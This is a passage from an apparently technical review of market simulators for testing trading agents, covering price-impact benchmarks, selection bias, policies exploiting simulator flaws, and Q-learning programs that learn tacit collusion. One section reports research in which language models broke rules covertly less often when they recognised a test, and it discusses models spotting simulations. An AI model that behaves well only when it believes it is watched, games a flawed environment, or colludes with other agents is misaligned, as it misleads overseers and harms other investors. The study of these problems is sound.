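| Google | 2,300 | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 0.18–1.67 |
| Nvidia | 3,100 | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 | 0.89–1.67 |
| Electronic Arts | 1,700 | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 1.18–1.37 |
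| *Reference for real markets* | | *0.5* | *about 0.5* | *about 0.5* |

Every exponent was too high. Nine of the 25 were above 1, which means each extra share moved the price more than the one before. With an exponent of 0.93, an order four times as large has 3.6 times the impact, compared with twice the impact at an exponent of 0.5.

The amplitudes were worse. On AMD, an order for only about 2,000 shares moved the simulated price by 17 to 70 bp, whereas an amplitude of 0.5 would have meant a move of about 4 bp. The networks did worst on Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks missing from their training data. They still reacted to the order, but the size of the reaction was far off.

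In most cases, the price kept moving in the order's direction after the order ended. The two big declines, both on Google, came from networks whose prices also drifted heavily without an injected order, so the researchers don't count them as relaxation.

The earlier comparison with blind runs shows that the excess impact came from the networks' reactions. In 16 of the 25 cases, the peak was more than ten times as high when the network could see the orders as when it couldn't.

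The networks' simulations were also inaccurate before anyone injected an order. In a real market, purchases tend to follow purchases for a long time, but the price doesn't form an easily predictable trend because other traders offset the buying. None of the networks reproduced this balance, and in 20 of the 25 cases their prices trended more than the real stock's.

These results cover one participation rate, one child order size and one schedule, during one month on one exchange. The researchers tested only orders that trade immediately, although large funds do much of their trading with limit orders that wait in the book. An agent that trades at 1% of market volume, or one that buys with limit orders, might do better or worse in the same simulator.

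### How wrong are the exponents?

The benchmark's exponents may be less wrong than they look, because Nigmatulin and colleagues fitted a curve to the price at each point during the metaorder, and the real price in Tokyo doesn't follow a pure square root over that period. *The "double" square-root law* reports that the average impact after i child orders is proportional to √(i + 4) − 2. This grows about sevenfold between the first child order and the tenth, while a plain square root would grow about threefold. A simple power law fitted to the whole Tokyo path has an exponent of about 0.7. The three lowest exponents in the benchmark (0.63, 0.66 and 0.69) could pass as realistic by that standard, though the markets and the fitting methods differ.

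Researchers also disagree about whether, in theory, an isolated order should follow the square-root law. In *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), Bonart derives the law from the fact that price changes are hard to predict, assuming that other traders have adapted to an investor who trades repeatedly. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, three researchers at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management reply that his argument implies an impact exponent of about 0.75, rather than 0.5, for an isolated order, which nobody has learned to recognise. They doubt this happens, because their fund's own isolated orders seem to follow the square-root law, but they are still checking. Every order the benchmark injects is isolated in this sense.

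Neither point accounts for the networks' failure to reproduce the impact of real trades. Most of their exponents are above 0.75, and a different target exponent wouldn't explain amplitudes of 2 to 50 or the lack of relaxation.

### Why the networks overreact

Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the price's failure to return to the network's short memory. To reproduce the return, the network must retain information about the price before the metaorder began, which is far outside the windows it trained on. They suggest trying longer windows and larger models.

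Their own results so far give little support to the memory explanation. Two of the networks are versions of others, but with longer windows of 4,000 messages. In ten comparisons across the five stocks, the version with the longer window had the higher exponent in eight. The memory explanation could still be right, because most of the differences are small, the versions also differ in other ways, and even 4,000 messages cover only a tenth of the AMD metaorder.

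Naviglio and colleagues give a different explanation, which is more convincing. 

In real markets, purchases follow purchases mainly because large investors split their orders. When a pension fund splits a purchase into a thousand orders, the earlier orders don't cause the later ones, because the fund had already decided to buy. Anonymous messages don't show which orders come from the same investor, so a model trained on them follows a test agent's purchase with more purchases, as if a large fund were behind it.

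The effect appeared in a simple linear model fitted to a month of Nasdaq trades in Amazon and Microsoft, with a metaorder lasting 1,000 trades. When the metaorder could trigger further trades at the rate the data implied, the price rose in almost a straight line and barely fell back. Without this triggering, the rise curved slightly, the price partly fell back, and the peak was about half as high. A small neural network trained on the Microsoft data also produced a nearly straight rise with no visible decay.

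Labelled data support this account. In London, where researchers could see which exchange member had placed each order, trades in the same direction clustered much more strongly within one member's orders than across members. Capital Fund Management's metaorders were also much more weakly linked to the rest of the market's trades than anonymous data would suggest.

Longer windows should help if memory is the problem, but could make things worse if the networks learn one investor's plan as though it were other people's reactions, because they would learn even longer runs of purchases. In the linear model, doubling the history from 2,000 to 4,000 trades did make the price path less realistic. Training a network on data that identify each trader, like the Tokyo records, might then help more than a longer window, since the network could learn which later orders came from someone else.

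### Impact that the designer builds in

A designer can avoid this problem by specifying the market's reaction by hand. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi did this in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) for four American shares trading at around $30: Intel, Verizon, AT&T and Pfizer. They started with a basic queue-reactive model, in which the impact of a metaorder grew linearly and the price stayed at its peak afterwards.

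They then added a running score of recent trades. Each purchase adds the square root of its size to the score, and each sale subtracts it. After t seconds, a trade's contribution is multiplied by (1 + t/50)^(−3/2). While the score is positive, the simulator multiplies the chance of a sale by e^(0.036 × score). While it is negative, purchases become more likely in the same way.

Suppose the agent buys 4 units, where a unit is the typical order size. The score rises by 2, which makes sell trades about 7% more likely. After 50 seconds, the purchase adds only 0.7 to the score and makes sell trades less than 3% more likely. If the agent buys 4 units ten times in quick succession, the score reaches about 20 and sell trades become twice as likely. The extra selling slows the price rise. It also continues for a while after the agent stops buying, which brings the price back down.

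Across 500,000 simulated metaorders, impact rose along a curve and then partly reversed, as in real markets. Including the effect of trades on prices also changed which strategies looked good. Without that effect, a strategy that traded on a price forecast earned more the larger the position it could hold, but with it, profits levelled off or fell beyond a certain size because the strategy's own trades used up its advantage.

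Noble and colleagues chose the number 0.036 by running the simulator repeatedly until a test metaorder came as close as possible to a theoretical curve that rises with the square root of time and then falls. The shape of the resulting curve is therefore not evidence that the simulator gets impact right. They say that their choice of curve is illustrative, and that a firm with its own trading records could use those instead.

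The theoretical curve may be wrong. It predicts that 41% of a metaorder's peak impact remains when the time since the order ended equals the time it took to execute, and that 15% remains after ten times as long. The empirical studies behind the benchmark found roughly two-thirds and one-half, so a simulator could match either the curve or the empirical results and fail to match the other. Noble and colleagues also plot impact as a fraction of its peak, so the plot doesn't show whether the order moved the price by the right amount.

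They also fitted the feedback directly to recorded trades, without relying on the theoretical curve. The results supported a similar shape, though with slower fading over the first few minutes. But these trades are anonymous, so the fit may also count things that merely follow a trade as effects of it.

A better test would be to tune the simulator on one kind of order and then try another. Noble and colleagues tuned theirs on a purchase of 10% of an hour's volume over ten minutes, which, taken literally, is more than a third of all trading during those ten minutes. Under the square-root law, the same purchase spread over 100 minutes should have about the same impact, but in the simulator it might not. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* shows that if a simple linear model in which impact fades at a fixed rate matches the square-root growth, an order executed ten times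 more slowly has only about a third of the impact in that model. Noble and colleagues' feedback isn't linear, so it may avoid this problem, but they don't report the test.

Other simulators model impact more crudely. In *TT-DAC-PS*, Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to sell ten American stocks in an environment where the price falls in proportion to the amount sold. Doubling a sale therefore doubles its impact, whereas under the square-root law the impact would rise by only 41%.

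An artificial market in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) reproduces the square-root law. But its response to each order depends on how long ago the metaorder began, which traders in an anonymous market can't directly observe. The researchers left the question of how impact decays after a metaorder ends for later work.

Built-in impact can still be useful. If a firm trusts the square-root law for the shares it trades, a simulator that imposes the law may be more useful than a network that overstates impact tenfold.

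### Smaller tests, and the gap for hand-written traders

Two earlier tests had better results than the benchmark. In MarS, a generative order-flow model, injected metaorders produced an impact curve shaped like a square root, and Bodor and Carlier measured an impact exponent of 0.55 for a metaorder of ten child orders, according to Nigmatulin and colleagues. Neither test separated the market's reaction from the mechanical effect of using up the order book.

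An exponent of 0.55 is also less reassuring over ten child orders than over a hundred, because by the Tokyo formula, real impact grows much faster than a square root at the start. A simulator whose exponent is already close to 0.5 by the tenth order may be flattening out too early. *M3* (2026), another generative model, lists estimating the impact of metaorders among its uses. Any simulator that reacts to orders can produce such an estimate, but only a comparison with real trades can show whether the estimate is any good.

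The benchmark doesn't include markets of hand-written traders like those in ABIDES. The ABIDES experiments described earlier are encouraging, because impact lasted and grew with order size. But they used single orders, not metaorders, and didn't compare the size of the price move with real data.

In principle, hand-written traders could do well on relaxation, where the neural networks do worst, because value traders pull the price back towards their estimates. But how quickly they do so depends on settings the designer chooses. The benchmark accepts any model that generates exchange messages, so someone could test this now.

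### What each type of simulator gets right

| Simulator | What it gets right | What it gets wrong | Orders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market replay | The immediate move as an order uses up the book | No lasting impact | Single large orders; metaorders of 100 child orders |
| Replay with an added impact formula | Amplitude of about 1 to 1.5 on AMD | Weak relaxation; the formula determines the answer | 100 child orders |
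| Zero-intelligence and Hawkes models | Cheap to run | No measurable impact on AMD | 100 child orders |
| Queue-reactive model | Some impact | Amplitude of only 0.09 on AMD | 100 child orders |
| Queue-reactive model with feedback | Curved rise and partial return | The designers tuned it to do this; size in basis points untested | 10% of an hour's volume in ten minutes |
| Generative order-flow models | A reaction that nobody wrote by hand | Too steep and too large, with no credible relaxation | 1,700 to 3,100 shares at 10% of market orders |
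| Hand-written traders (ABIDES) | Lasting impact that grows with size | Exponent and amplitude for metaorders untested | Single large orders |

For markets made up of learning agents, even this much is missing, since Mohl and colleagues left market impact to future work.

The benchmark's orders are also small for an institution. Metaorders in Tokyo are most often between 0.1% and 1% of a day's volume, and a few reach 10%, about the largest size at which researchers have observed the square-root law. A simulator that passed with orders of 2,000 shares could still fail with orders of 200,000, where an agent's impact costs matter most.

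Nigmatulin and colleagues compared their simulators with a general law, and Noble and colleagues compared theirs with a theoretical curve. Neither team used records of real metaorders in the same shares over the same period. Brokers and large funds have such records and could use them to check a simulator's impact in basis points against what they actually paid.

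## What changes when the trader under test is a learned policy?

A simulator's errors do more harm when the trader is a learned policy. If a person writes a trading rule and then tests it, the errors may raise or lower its score, more or less by chance. But training tries thousands of ways of trading and keeps whatever scores best, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

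Testing a learned policy raises four problems. The winning policy's score overstates how good it is, because the policy was selected for that score. The policy may exploit mistakes in how the simulator models market impact. Its trades may also create market conditions missing from the data used to build the simulator. Once it goes live, other traders adapt to it, and the policy itself may keep learning. None of the experiments described below traded real money, so it is hard to say how much each problem costs in practice.

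### The winner's score is too good

Suppose a firm compares ten schedules for buying the same block of shares, and each would cost 10 bp in the real market. The simulator estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 bp. The firm picks the schedule with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost, so the chosen schedule appears to cost 10 − 1.54 × 3 = 5.4 bp.

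The bias grows with the number of candidates. The best of 100 equally good schedules would appear to cost about 2.5 bp, and the best of 1,000 about 0.3 bp. Reinforcement learning may try far more variants, but many are nearly identical, so their errors are similar and the bias grows more slowly than in this example.

The firm may also pick the wrong schedule. If one schedule truly costs 9 bp and another 10 bp, errors of this size make the worse one look cheaper 41% of the time.

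The remedy depends on where the errors come from. If the firm ran too few simulations, it can run the winner again with new random numbers, and the new estimate will be right on average. But if the simulator makes some schedules look better than they are, for example because its traders don't react to slow buying, every run will repeat the error, and the firm will need evidence from outside the simulator.

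The choice of background traders can matter as much as the choice of policy. Zou and Siebers (2025), in *StockMARL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to trade four American stocks among six kinds of hand-written traders. They first tried five mixes of these traders, and the agent's average return ranged from −7.4% to 8.0% depending on the mix. Reporting only the best result would have been misleading.

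Instead, they designed a new mix and tested the agent on data they had held back. The agent made 9.3% according to the results table, but 15.9% according to the discussion. A trader that bought and sold at random made 14.7%, though its results varied much more. The learned agent did better on some other measures, including a yearly return that accounts for when money went in and out. But its orders were filled at the day's opening price, so the test provides little information about its market impact.

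### Training takes advantage of cheap impact

In an earlier example, an agent that expected to gain 12 bp before impact bought 1% of the daily volume. A simulator whose traders reacted half as strongly as real ones overstated the agent's profit, but the trade was still worth making.

A learned policy can also choose its order size, which makes the same error much worse. In that example, buying a fraction q of the daily volume really costs 66.7 × √q bp on average. The most profitable size is 1.44% of the daily volume. At that size, the policy pays 8 bp in impact and keeps 4 bp, or about $5,800 if $1 billion of the stock trades each day.

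Impact costs half as much in the simulator as in the real market, so the policy learns to buy 5.76% of the daily volume, four times the right amount. In the simulator, it again appears to pay 8 bp and keep 4 bp, for a profit of about $23,000. In the real market, it pays 16 bp and loses about $23,000, even though it does exactly what it was trained to do.

### Round trips that pay only in the simulator

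A worse mistake is to use an impact formula that lets a policy make money from impact alone. A trader who knows nothing about where the price is going shouldn't expect to profit from a round trip, which is a series of trades that leaves the trader with the same number of shares as before. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, studied which impact formulas make such profits possible.

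Suppose every trade moves the price permanently by k times the square root of its size, and fills at the new price. The price starts at P, and the policy does the following:

- It buys one unit nine times. Each purchase raises the price by k, so the policy pays P + k, then P + 2k, and so on up to P + 9k. The total is 9P + 45k.
- It sells all nine units at once. The sale lowers the price by k × √9 = 3k, from P + 9k to P + 6k. The policy receives 9P + 54k.

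The profit is 9k, or $9 if a unit is 100 shares and k is one cent. With 100 purchases and one sale of 100 units, the profit is 3,950k, or $3,950. The simulator sets no limit on this profit, and a trader could not earn it in a real market.

Huberman and Stanzl proved that if impact is permanent and the formula doesn't change over time, only a linear formula rules out unlimited profits of this kind. With a linear formula, selling nine units would lower the price by 9k, back to P, and the policy would lose 45k. If trades also have a temporary impact, only the permanent part has to be linear.

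This doesn't contradict the square-root law, which describes whole metaorders. Under the law, buying nine units moves the price by about 3k whether the fund uses one order or nine. In the example, nine small purchases move it by 9k because the designer applied the formula to each child order separately.

Real impact also fades, which changes the conditions for ruling out price manipulation. Gatheral (2009) summarises these conditions in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*. If impact fades exponentially, it must be linear in the quantity traded. If it fades more slowly, as a power law, it can grow as a power of the quantity, but only some combinations of the two exponents rule out manipulation. So a designer can't choose realistic curves for size and fading independently and expect the model to be free of manipulation.

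Some market impact formulas don't allow profitable round trips. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) sets up the model differently from Gatheral and gets permanent impact that flattens as trade size grows, without allowing such trips. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) proves that its own model doesn't allow them either. In that model, selling back after a large purchase moves the price considerably more than a simpler model of fading impact would predict. The paper adds that trading algorithms built on a model with profitable round trips would become unstable.

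A simulator without an explicit impact formula can have the same flaw. The basic Hawkes model ignores order size, so if sales work the same way as purchases, nine small purchases attract far more buying than one large sale attracts selling. A policy could learn to buy in small pieces and sell all at once, if the order book were deep enough to absorb the sale. Nigmatulin and colleagues likewise warn that schedules that do well against their neural networks could do badly in a real order book.

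Some profitable round trips may also work in real markets, however. *Optimal attacks* reports that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still allow profitable round trips if other traders follow rules based on the price, because a trade today then forces them to trade later. For example, a policy could exploit the momentum traders in ABIDES by buying, waiting for them to follow, and selling to them at a higher price. Real investors follow trends too, so the same strategy might work on them, but regulators could well treat it as market manipulation.

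A firm can look for this problem before it trains its real policy by training a test policy that has no forecasts, starts with no shares, must end with none, and is rewarded only for profit. In a sound simulator, this policy should learn to do nothing. If it makes money, the firm should look at its trades. Even if it makes none, the simulator may still allow a profitable round trip that the policy failed to find.

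### Situations missing from the data

Researchers usually fit a simulator to data from a market in which the new policy wasn't trading. Once the policy starts trading, it can create situations that were rare in that data. For example, a queue-reactive model may be fitted to a month of data in which the three best price levels were empty only a few times, so its order rates for those moments are little better than guesses. A policy that sends large orders will empty those levels repeatedly, and the simulator will then have to rely on those rates.

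In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, the more shares the added agent traded, the more the simulated price tended to reverse its recent moves, so the policy was learning in a different market from the one the researchers had fitted. Stronger reversals could make the cost of selling look too low, because the price recovers between sales.

The variety of the simulated data also matters. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) trained neural networks entirely on synthetic order flow, then had them predict one day of real Nasdaq messages for five stocks. How well they predicted these messages depended on whether the synthetic data covered the statistical properties of the real data. These networks only predicted orders, but a policy that trades also can't learn how to respond to something the simulator never produces.

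A common check is to test a policy on stocks it wasn't trained on. *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (2026) trained execution policies on 954 stocks, tested them on others, and compared their costs with those of a policy whose training data included the test stocks. The difference in costs is called the transfer gap, and a gap near zero looks like success.

The paper shows that a small gap is only weak evidence, because both policies can share the same flaw. Suppose the best possible policy would cost 8 bp, but a policy trained on the test stocks and one trained without them each cost 12 bp. The gap is zero, although both policies cost 4 bp more than necessary. In an experiment with pendulums, a standard control problem, the comparison policy got half its training data from the test system and still removed only 0.188 of an avoidable control cost of 0.614. For the same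 reason, a policy that performs equally well in two simulators may be making the same mistake in both.

### Training across several simulators

Domain randomisation can make a policy less dependent on a simulator's settings by changing them throughout training. *SAiFE-gym* (2026) does this for an agent that supplies liquidity to an automated crypto exchange. It draws new values for volatility and the amount of random trading for each training episode. The agent can't observe these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works reasonably well across the whole range.

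A firm could randomise impact in the same way. Suppose the earlier agent, which expects to gain 12 bp, trades in a market where Y, the constant in the square-root law, is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A policy that knew Y would buy 5.76%, 1.44% or 0.36% of the daily volume, respectively. A policy that doesn't know Y and maximises its average profit buys about 1.1%. It makes about 5 bp if Y is 0.5 and loses about 2 bp if Y is 1. A policy trained only on Y = 0.25 would do much worse, because it would buy 5.76% and lose 4 bp if Y were 0.5 and 20 bp if Y were 1.

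The firm still has to choose the range. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real market, while the policy will hardly trade if the range is too wide. For example, the simulators tested on AMD shares had amplitudes from almost zero to more than 8, and a policy that had to avoid losses in all of them would place only tiny orders.

Randomising a simulator's settings doesn't change its rules. No setting of ABIDES, for example, lets trading affect the fundamental value, so a policy trained there can't learn that a large buyer may change other people's opinion of what a share is worth. It therefore makes sense to use more than one kind of simulator, such as one with hand-written traders and one with a generative order-flow model.

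This also reduces selection bias if the simulators' errors are independent. In the example with ten schedules, averaging the results of four such simulators would halve the error, and the winner would appear to cost 7.7 bp instead of 5.4. But simulators often share data or assumptions. All five neural networks in the last section's benchmark overreacted to large orders, so averaging them would not have helped much. It would be sensible to keep one simulator, preferably of a different kind, out of training and use it only for the final test.

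*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained its agents in ABIDES, points out that a simulator always differs somewhat from the real market, even after researchers have validated it for a particular asset. It suggests training directly in the market as an alternative. That would remove the simulator's errors, but the policy would make its early mistakes with real money.

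### Other traders adapt, and so does the policy

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that relationships estimated from past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. The same problem affects trading simulators. A simulator fitted to last year's orders describes how people traded before the learned policy arrived. If the policy buys in equal slices every morning, real traders may notice the pattern and buy just before it does, but simulated traders with fixed rules will not.

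Trading signals offer some evidence of how quickly an advantage can shrink. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, cites a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff of signals that seemed to predict share returns. Returns were lower after the period originally studied, and lower still after publication. Selection bias could explain the first decline, while the further decline after publication fits the idea that other investors read the research and traded on it. The review also cites a study in which a language model's classifications of news headlines predicted share prices, but less well as more people used the technology.

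These studies concern forecasts, and it is less clear how fast traders adapt to the way someone executes orders. A small fund might trade the same way for years without anyone noticing, but other traders have much more reason to study a policy that handles a tenth of a share's trading volume.

Background traders that learn could reproduce some of this adaptation. Yao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* (2024), using the market mentioned earlier, where every order comes from a learning agent with its own neural network and goals. They compared three groups: agents that trained for ten hours and then kept learning during the simulation, the same agents with learning switched off after the ten hours, and untrained agents. They ran the experiment with ten sets of random starting values.

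Yao and colleagues concluded that agents that kept learning produced the most realistic market. But they judged realism by stylised facts from a single day of trading in Google, Apple and Amazon, 21 June 2012, the same day that *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* used for its test on real data. Yao and colleagues' market of 100 zero-intelligence traders also reproduced some of these facts, including frequent extreme price moves, though less closely. These results don't show that the learning agents adapt to a new competitor in the same way, or at the same speed, as real traders.

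The three groups would still be a useful model for testing a trading policy. A firm could test its policy with learning switched off, let it learn in the simulator, and then test it again. If the policy's orders had become much larger or more concentrated, the first test would be a poor guide to how the released policy would trade.

### An experiment with imitated traders

Many studies of learned trading policies don't model the market's reaction. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that many include only the direct impact of an order or ignore impact entirely. Live tests are hard to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early study from 2006 that used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq data but tested its execution policies on historical data rather than in live trading.

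In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Yu tried to do better by training the background traders on data. They took minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index, and divided them at major highs and lows into rising, falling and sideways periods.

For each training period, the researchers used hindsight to label the minutes when a trader should have bought or sold. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions using only information available at the time. This produced ten background traders. Another network weighted the ten traders' proposed actions to predict the next price change. The researchers then trained a reinforcement-learning policy in this market, adding its orders to those of the background traders.

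They tested the policy on 12 periods it hadn't seen and compared it with buying and holding the fund, with a reinforcement-learning policy trained on the recorded data, and with an imitation policy trained on the same data:

| | Policy trained in the simulator | Buy and hold | Reinforcement learning on recorded data | Imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in rising markets | 12.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
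| Return in falling markets | −6.6% | −14.2% | −14.2% | −1.3% |
| Return in sideways markets | 0.3% | −1.6% | −1.6% | −1.6% |
| Average return, all 12 periods | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | −0.6% |
| Average largest fall from a peak | −5.0% | −9.1% | −9.1% | −3.0% |

The policy trained in the simulator lost less than half as much as the fund in falling markets. Zhang and Yu attribute its caution to the simulator, which penalized aggressive trading through market impact.

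Most of the policy's protection against losses could come from just holding less of the fund. An investor with half their money in the fund and half in cash would have made about 9.3% in the rising markets and lost about 7.1% in the falling ones, and the policy did somewhat better than this. The reinforcement-learning baseline adds little to the comparison because its returns were almost exactly the same as those from buying and holding.

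The bigger problem is that the 12 tests used historical prices, which didn't respond to the policy's orders. The policy had been trained in a simulated market where its orders did move the price, so we can't tell from the results whether that simulated impact was realistic. The network that set the simulated price was also trained on periods when the policy wasn't trading, so it had no data on how far an additional trader's order should move the price. The simulator also has no order book, so it doesn't reproduce even the mechanical part of impact.

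The paper's conclusion calls the system "deployed", but its plan for future work lists several months of paper trading, without real money, before live use. The method is a promising way to create varied background traders. The experiment gives some evidence that training among them makes a policy more cautious, but doesn't yet show that the policy would do better in a market that reacts to its trades.

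### Can an AI trader tell a simulation from a real market?

Researchers who study people in laboratories worry about external validity, or whether the results also hold outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that this is much less of a concern when going from simulated to real markets with AI traders, because "they do not know the difference between the two". On this view, simulated experiments are quite credible evidence about how AI will affect real markets.

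Goldstein's experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of the expected payoff of each action in each situation and updates it after every trade. Nothing in the table represents being in an experiment, so a Q-learning trader can't behave better because someone is watching. Another advantage is that researchers can run the same program a firm would use, whereas experiments on people often use students in place of professional traders.

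But a result can fail outside the laboratory even if the subjects behave as they normally would, because the laboratory differs from the real market. A Q-learning trader learns only from its own profits and losses. If the simulated market rewards the wrong trades, the program learns the wrong strategy, as the policy in the earlier example did when it bought four times too much. In Goldstein's experiments, whether the programs colluded depended on how much noise there was in the market, so applying the result to a real market requires knowing how noisy that market is, with noise defined as it was in the experiments.

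This problem may well be larger for a program than for a person. If a laboratory experiment leaves out the effect of large orders on prices, a professional trader still knows about it from experience, but a Q-learning program that has traded only in the laboratory has had no chance to learn it. Goldstein's argument therefore removes one threat to external validity but doesn't address the simulation-to-reality gap.

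A simulated market may not show how a language model would behave in a real one, because the model may behave better if it recognises the test. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that some models were less likely to break rules covertly when they recognised that they were being tested, though the experiments weren't about trading.

Trading simulations contain plenty of clues that they aren't real. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* cites research showing that language models can recall financial figures and events from their training data, even when obvious identifiers such as company names are hidden. A model that recognises the crash of March 2020 in a replay can infer that the market isn't live.

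If a model buys 700 shares, the price impact is the same whether or not it thinks the market is real, so recognising the test matters less for measuring price impact than for studying the model's choices. A model that recognises the test may choose a different order, respect a limit it would otherwise ignore, or avoid something that looks like manipulation. A firm can check for this by giving the model current market data and recording the orders it would send, without sending them. The firm can then compare these orders with the model's choices under similar conditions in the simulator. A large difference would be a warning, though it could also come from unrealistic simulated data.

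## What happens when several AI agents trade in the same simulated market?

Several AI agents in one market can cause problems that wouldn't show up if each were tested alone. If many buy at once, each pays a higher price because of the others' orders. If there are only a few, they may learn to trade less than competitors normally would, which raises their profits at other investors' expense. Experiments have produced both behaviours, but mostly in simplified markets without an order book. These experiments show what agents can learn to do but provide little evidence of how far real prices would move.

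### Fifty copies of the same agent

Suppose an agent buys 0.1% of a share's daily volume. Under the square-root law, with Y at 0.5 and daily volatility of 200 bp, it moves the price by about 3 bp. If fifty copies of the agent each buy that amount at the same time, they buy 5% of the daily volume and move the price by 0.5 × 200 × √0.05, or about 22 bp.

A profitable strategy can lose money when many copies of the same agent use it at once. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of a stock that trades $1 billion a day, and expects to gain 12 basis points (bp) before price impact. Trading alone, it pays about 2.1 bp in impact on average and makes about $990. Alongside 49 copies, it pays about 14.9 bp and loses about $290. The strategy starts losing money once 33 copies trade together. Testing a single copy can't reveal this, however realistic the other simulated traders are.

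This calculation treats the fifty purchases as one metaorder. The Tokyo data give some support for that, because artificial metaorders made by shuffling traders' identities followed the same curve as real ones. But real investors often trade in the same direction, so the 3 bp for a single agent may already include some of the effect of other investors' orders.

The result also depends on how many agents take the same side. If 30 copies buy and 20 sell, and the sales offset part of the purchases, the net purchase is only 1% of daily volume and the price moves by 10 basis points.

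A simulator can easily run fifty copies of an agent, but errors in its impact curve matter more as the number of copies grows. Under the square-root law, fifty times the volume has about seven times the impact. One of the neural networks tested on AMD shares had an exponent of 0.93 rather than 0.5, which would make the impact 38 times as large. Even if that simulator got the 3 bp impact of one agent right, it would predict a move of about 120 bp for fifty.

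Goldstein points out that a learning algorithm changes in response to its environment, which includes other learning algorithms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) also warns that agents can behave well individually and still produce bad results as a group.

### Why two agents might hold back

Now suppose only two agents trade, and each can choose how much to buy. Both expect to gain 12 bp before impact. If each buys the amount that is most profitable given the other's purchase, they buy 1.04% of the daily volume each. Both would earn more by buying less, but each would then be tempted to buy more while the other held back:

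| | First agent buys | Second agent buys | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.04% | 1.04% | $2,490 | $2,490 |
| Both hold back | 0.72% | 0.72% | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Only the first holds back | 0.72% | 1.17% | $2,040 | $3,320 |

Human traders would normally need to talk to each other to keep such an arrangement going, and competition authorities look for evidence of that communication. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs can learn to limit their trading without communicating.

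Their simulated market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. It has four kinds of participants:

- informed speculators (two in the main experiments), who know what an asset is worth and choose how much to trade;
- noise traders, who buy or sell random amounts;
- investors who ignore news and simply buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above;
- a market maker, who sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, can't tell them apart, and sets the price.

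Each round has a new asset that expires when the round ends, much like an option on its last day. Everyone trades at a single price, which moves in proportion to the total quantity ordered. Because this stylised market has no order book and its price impact is linear, the experiment can't show how many basis points a real order would cost.

A speculator's profit is the quantity it buys times the gap between the asset's value and its price. Suppose good news makes the asset worth $1 more than usual. In the model, two competing speculators buy until the price has risen by 67 cents. If they acted as a perfect cartel, they would each buy a quarter less, the price would rise by only 50 cents, and their profits would be 12.5% higher.

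### How the programs learned to do it

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program sees the current asset's value and the previous round's value and price. This gives 3,100 possible situations, and in each one the program can choose among 15 order sizes. After each round, it updates its estimate of the long-run payoff from the choice it made:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

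If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 40 and the highest estimate for the next situation is 90, the new estimate is about 100.3. The program starts by choosing mostly at random and gradually shifts to the choices with the highest estimates. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

When there was little noise trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. That is about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could make.

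They did this with a price-trigger strategy. Both programs trade cautiously as long as the price moves only moderately in response to news. If the price moves too far, which suggests that someone traded aggressively, both trade aggressively in the next round and earn less. This threat makes it unprofitable for either program to trade aggressively first.

The programs learn the threat without being programmed to make it and without any concept of punishment. Early in training, large orders get high estimates because the opponent often chooses at random. Once both programs regularly place large orders, profits fall, and so do the estimates for those orders. Through occasional random choices, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a round with a moderate price move. Small orders lead to another moderate price move, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price move,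 large orders still have the highest estimates, so the programs place them, and this acts as the punishment.

Dou and colleagues checked this by adding unexpected noise orders after training. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on what the programs did next. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all triggered similarly aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker response in the round after that. The programs couldn't detect that noise had moved the price, so they punished each other for a price move neither had caused.

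The researchers also trained programs that couldn't see the previous price. These programs didn't learn to punish, and their extra profit disappeared. This is the best evidence that the original programs were using the price to monitor each other.

### When the market is noisy

The researchers then made the noise trading a thousand times larger. The programs could now infer almost nothing from the price about what the other speculator had done, so a price trigger couldn't work. They still earned more than they would have by competing, but through a less sophisticated mechanism.

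Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy heavily too. The price jumps and the program makes a big loss. It lowers its profit estimate for that order size and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders sell instead, the program makes a big profit and repeats the order until its luck averages out. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so both programs tend to abandon them, and each benefits because the other trades too cautiously.

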